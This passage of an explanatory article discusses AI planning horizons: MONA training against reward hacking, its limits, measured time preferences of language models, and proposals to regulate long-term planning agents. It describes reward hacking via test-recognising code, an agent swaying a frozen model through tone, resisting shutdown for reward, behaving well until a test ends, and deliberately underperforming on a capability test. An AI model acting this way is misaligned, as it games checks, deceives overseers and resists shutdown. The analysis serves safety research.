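An agent trained with MONA will generally earn less measured reward than one that optimises over the whole task. The lower reward was an advantage in the coding task, where much of the extra reward came from cheating, but it would be a loss in a game with a perfectly specified reward. Farquhar and colleagues cite move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol, which experts first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer who could not foresee the move's value would not have approved it, so an agent trained with MONA would probably not have learned it.

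The researchers therefore don't recommend MONA for current systems, where they consider monitoring and correction sufficient. They intend it for future systems whose plans people can't reliably evaluate. The lost performance would matter more for those systems, because part of the reason to build them is to get plans that people wouldn't have thought of.

### Approval that depends on outcomes

Approval can bring long-term aims back if it depends on later outcomes. In one version of the loan task, a second, frozen model made the decision from the agent's summary, and that decision served as the approval for the summary. The agent learned to influence the frozen model through the summary's tone, so the decisions again depended on nationality. Each update still used only one step, but the approval for that step included the outcome of the next step.

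The researchers describe several ways for an overseer to produce approval. In the safest, the overseer predicts how it would finish the task itself and approves actions that would help. This limits the agent to plans the overseer could carry out. The overseer can instead judge how useful an action would be to the agent, which allows more plans, or ask a more powerful predictor such as a prediction market. But traders might foresee that a trick will earn a high reward and raise their estimate without telling the overseer why. At the other extreme, the overseer waits for the final result and uses it as approval, which recreates ordinary reinforcement learning.

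Heath tested approval from simple trained classifiers, which are closer to the imperfect overseers that real systems would have. One classifier predicted the intended behaviour, another predicted reward hacking, and the difference between the two served as the reward. The best agent trained this way never hacked, but showed the intended behaviour in only 11.9% of cases. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at the task has little opportunity to hack. These were small pilots, mostly with a single run per setting. The best agent trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, so its low score may mean only that it needed more training.

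### What a short horizon does not prevent

A myopic agent can still do harm that brings reward quickly. In the coding task, the agent could cheat in a single step by writing code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. MONA does not prevent this. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step small enough that the overseer can evaluate it and the agent cannot do unacceptable damage within it. For a very capable agent, such a step might be very short.

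An episodic agent can also resist shutdown within an episode. If it receives a reward of 1 per step and someone is about to switch it off with nine steps left, staying on is worth 9, so it will resist if doing so means giving up less than 9 in reward. A short horizon limits how much reward the agent will give up to stay on, but that limit may still be high enough for it to take a harmful action.

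The agent also has no reason to avoid damage that occurs after its cut-off, including damage to itself. Designers who remove the motive for self-preservation therefore need another way to make the agent careful with its equipment, such as approval.

Some useful work also requires actions whose benefits come only much later. A research agent might have to spend weeks building an instrument before it can measure anything. With a one-day horizon, it would start only if someone rewarded each day's progress. Whoever set those rewards would have to understand the plan, so such approval moves much of the planning from the agent to the overseer.

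### The discount factor in training

In a trained neural network, γ usually has a different role than in an expectimax planner. It determines how much credit the training algorithm gives an action for later rewards, and the finished network need not contain any corresponding number.

The value of γ can be misleading even during training. Heath notes that the published code for training MONA with neural networks uses γ = 1. The short horizon comes from dividing each run into short pieces before the network learns from them. Someone who checked only γ would wrongly conclude that the agent was trained to value all future reward equally.

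Short-sighted training can also produce longer-term behaviour. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of language models, which learn to predict one piece of text at a time but write coherent paragraphs. They also warn that if developers give a model a lasting character, it may pursue reward hacks that its reinforcement learning did not encourage. MONA removes one incentive for long-term schemes but does not guarantee that the resulting policy won't pursue any.

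Even with perfect optimisation, a longer horizon does not always lead to better choices. In a three-step example from the same paper, an agent that looks one step ahead happens to choose the best path and earns 91, while an agent that looks two steps ahead chooses the other path and earns −91. An agent with a short horizon might similarly start a long reward hack by luck, because the first step gives a high reward by itself, and then discover the rest.

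### Measured time preferences of language models

Researchers can't infer a model's horizon from its training settings, so they have tried to measure its time preferences directly. They usually offer the model a choice between a sum of money now and a larger sum later.

Two studies disagree on whether language models discount more steeply than people do. *LLM economicus?* (2024) used amounts up to $1,000 and delays from one month to 50 years, and found that every model it tested discounted more steeply than people. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) found that newer models discounted three to eight times less steeply than people. They report hyperbolic discount rates below 0.005 for the models and about 0.013 for people. If these rates are per day, as is usual for the questionnaire they used, money 100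 days away keeps at least 67% of its value for the models and about 43% for people. The two studies used different models and questions, so they do not establish that language models have become more patient.

Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, studied the shape of models' discount curves by offering them $1,000 now or between $500 and $30,000 after 1 to 60 months. A hyperbolic curve fitted GPT-4o's choices closely, and such curves fitted larger models better than smaller ones. This shape alone doesn't support the paper's conclusion that larger models place considerable weight on the future. A hyperbolic agent with κ = 1 per month gives money 60 months away a weight of 1.6%, while a geometric agent with a monthly γ of 0.99 gives it 55%.

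Some models may not have a stable discount function. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) varied the delay and the extra money offered for waiting, and found that most models' choices did not follow the regular pattern that discounting predicts. In the study by Rios-Sialer and colleagues, asking for step-by-step reasoning made a 4-billion-parameter model less patient and an 8-billion-parameter model more patient.

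The same researchers also tested whether models respect a deadline. Models chose between $20,000 in six months and a much larger sum in ten years. In the key cases, the deadline was one to five years away, so only the smaller sum could arrive in time. The small model they studied most closely, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, chose the larger sum about half the time, mostly because of the order of the options. Several frontier models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose correctly 95–100% of the time, so the failure in small models is not a general limit of language models. However, respecting a stated deadline is a different ability from having a fixed horizon of one's own.

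Developers may be able to change a model's time preference after training. Rios-Sialer and colleagues added a calculated signal to the internal activity of the same small model, which raised the odds of it favouring long-term completions over short-term ones to about 3.4 times their original value. A stronger signal made the model's writing worse. The researchers call the evidence for this kind of control suggestive.

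Answers about money may also be a poor guide to how a model acts as an agent. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, compared language models' answers in standard preference tests with their choices in three games about shared resources. Preferences estimated from the tests did not consistently predict behaviour in the games, but behavioural models fitted to one game helped predict choices in the others. The tests concerned fairness, other players' payoffs and the environment, so this is only indirect evidence about time preferences.

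Their method offers a better way to measure a horizon. It estimates a discount factor from the model's choices and, separately, how often the model considers only the next step. Suppose a model considers the whole game in nine decisions out of ten and only the next step in the tenth. A single discount factor would make it seem moderately impatient in every decision, although it is usually far-sighted. For safety, the nine far-sighted decisions may matter more than the average.

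All these studies tested finished models, so they can't show how a different discount factor in training would have changed the results.

### Regulating long-term planning agents

In *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (*Science*, 2024), Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, argue that long-term planning agents have an incentive to deceive people and thwart human control, whether or not developers trained them by reinforcement learning. They propose that governments should not permit developers to build sufficiently capable agents of this kind, and should strictly control the resources needed to build them. The abstract also mentions mandatory reporting.

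They propose a ban because they think testing is unlikely to reveal the danger. This is more plausible if the agent is patient. Suppose an agent can gain reward by misbehaving, but only if it first behaves well through a test of 1,000 steps. At γ = 0.9999, the later reward keeps 90% of its weight, so the agent has good reason to wait. At γ = 0.99, it keeps only 0.004%. A patient agent that recognises a test may therefore behave well until the test ends, so its developers can learn little from good results about what it will do afterwards.

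Deciding which systems the proposal covers is difficult. The discount factor in the training code doesn't determine how far ahead a system plans, and the measured preferences of language models can change with the wording of the question. A test of planning ability would be more direct, but a capable agent with a reason to avoid regulation might deliberately do badly on it. Controls on computing power and other resources avoid this problem, but they also restrict systems that do not plan far ahead.

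A ban would also prevent useful long-term planning. Whether this loss is worth accepting depends on how likely a capable long-term planner is to seek control, which the theorems about power do not establish for trained systems. It also depends on how much of the useful work short-horizon designs can do. MONA's results on small tasks are encouraging, but they don't show that overseers could guide a highly capable agent through months of work.

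*Position: AI agents should be regulated based on autonomous action sequences* (2025) proposes regulating agents instead by the sequences of actions they carry out on their own, which a regulator could observe more easily than a planning horizon. But an agent may choose each of a thousand consecutive actions only for its immediate reward, while another may need only one action to start a scheme whose reward comes a year later.
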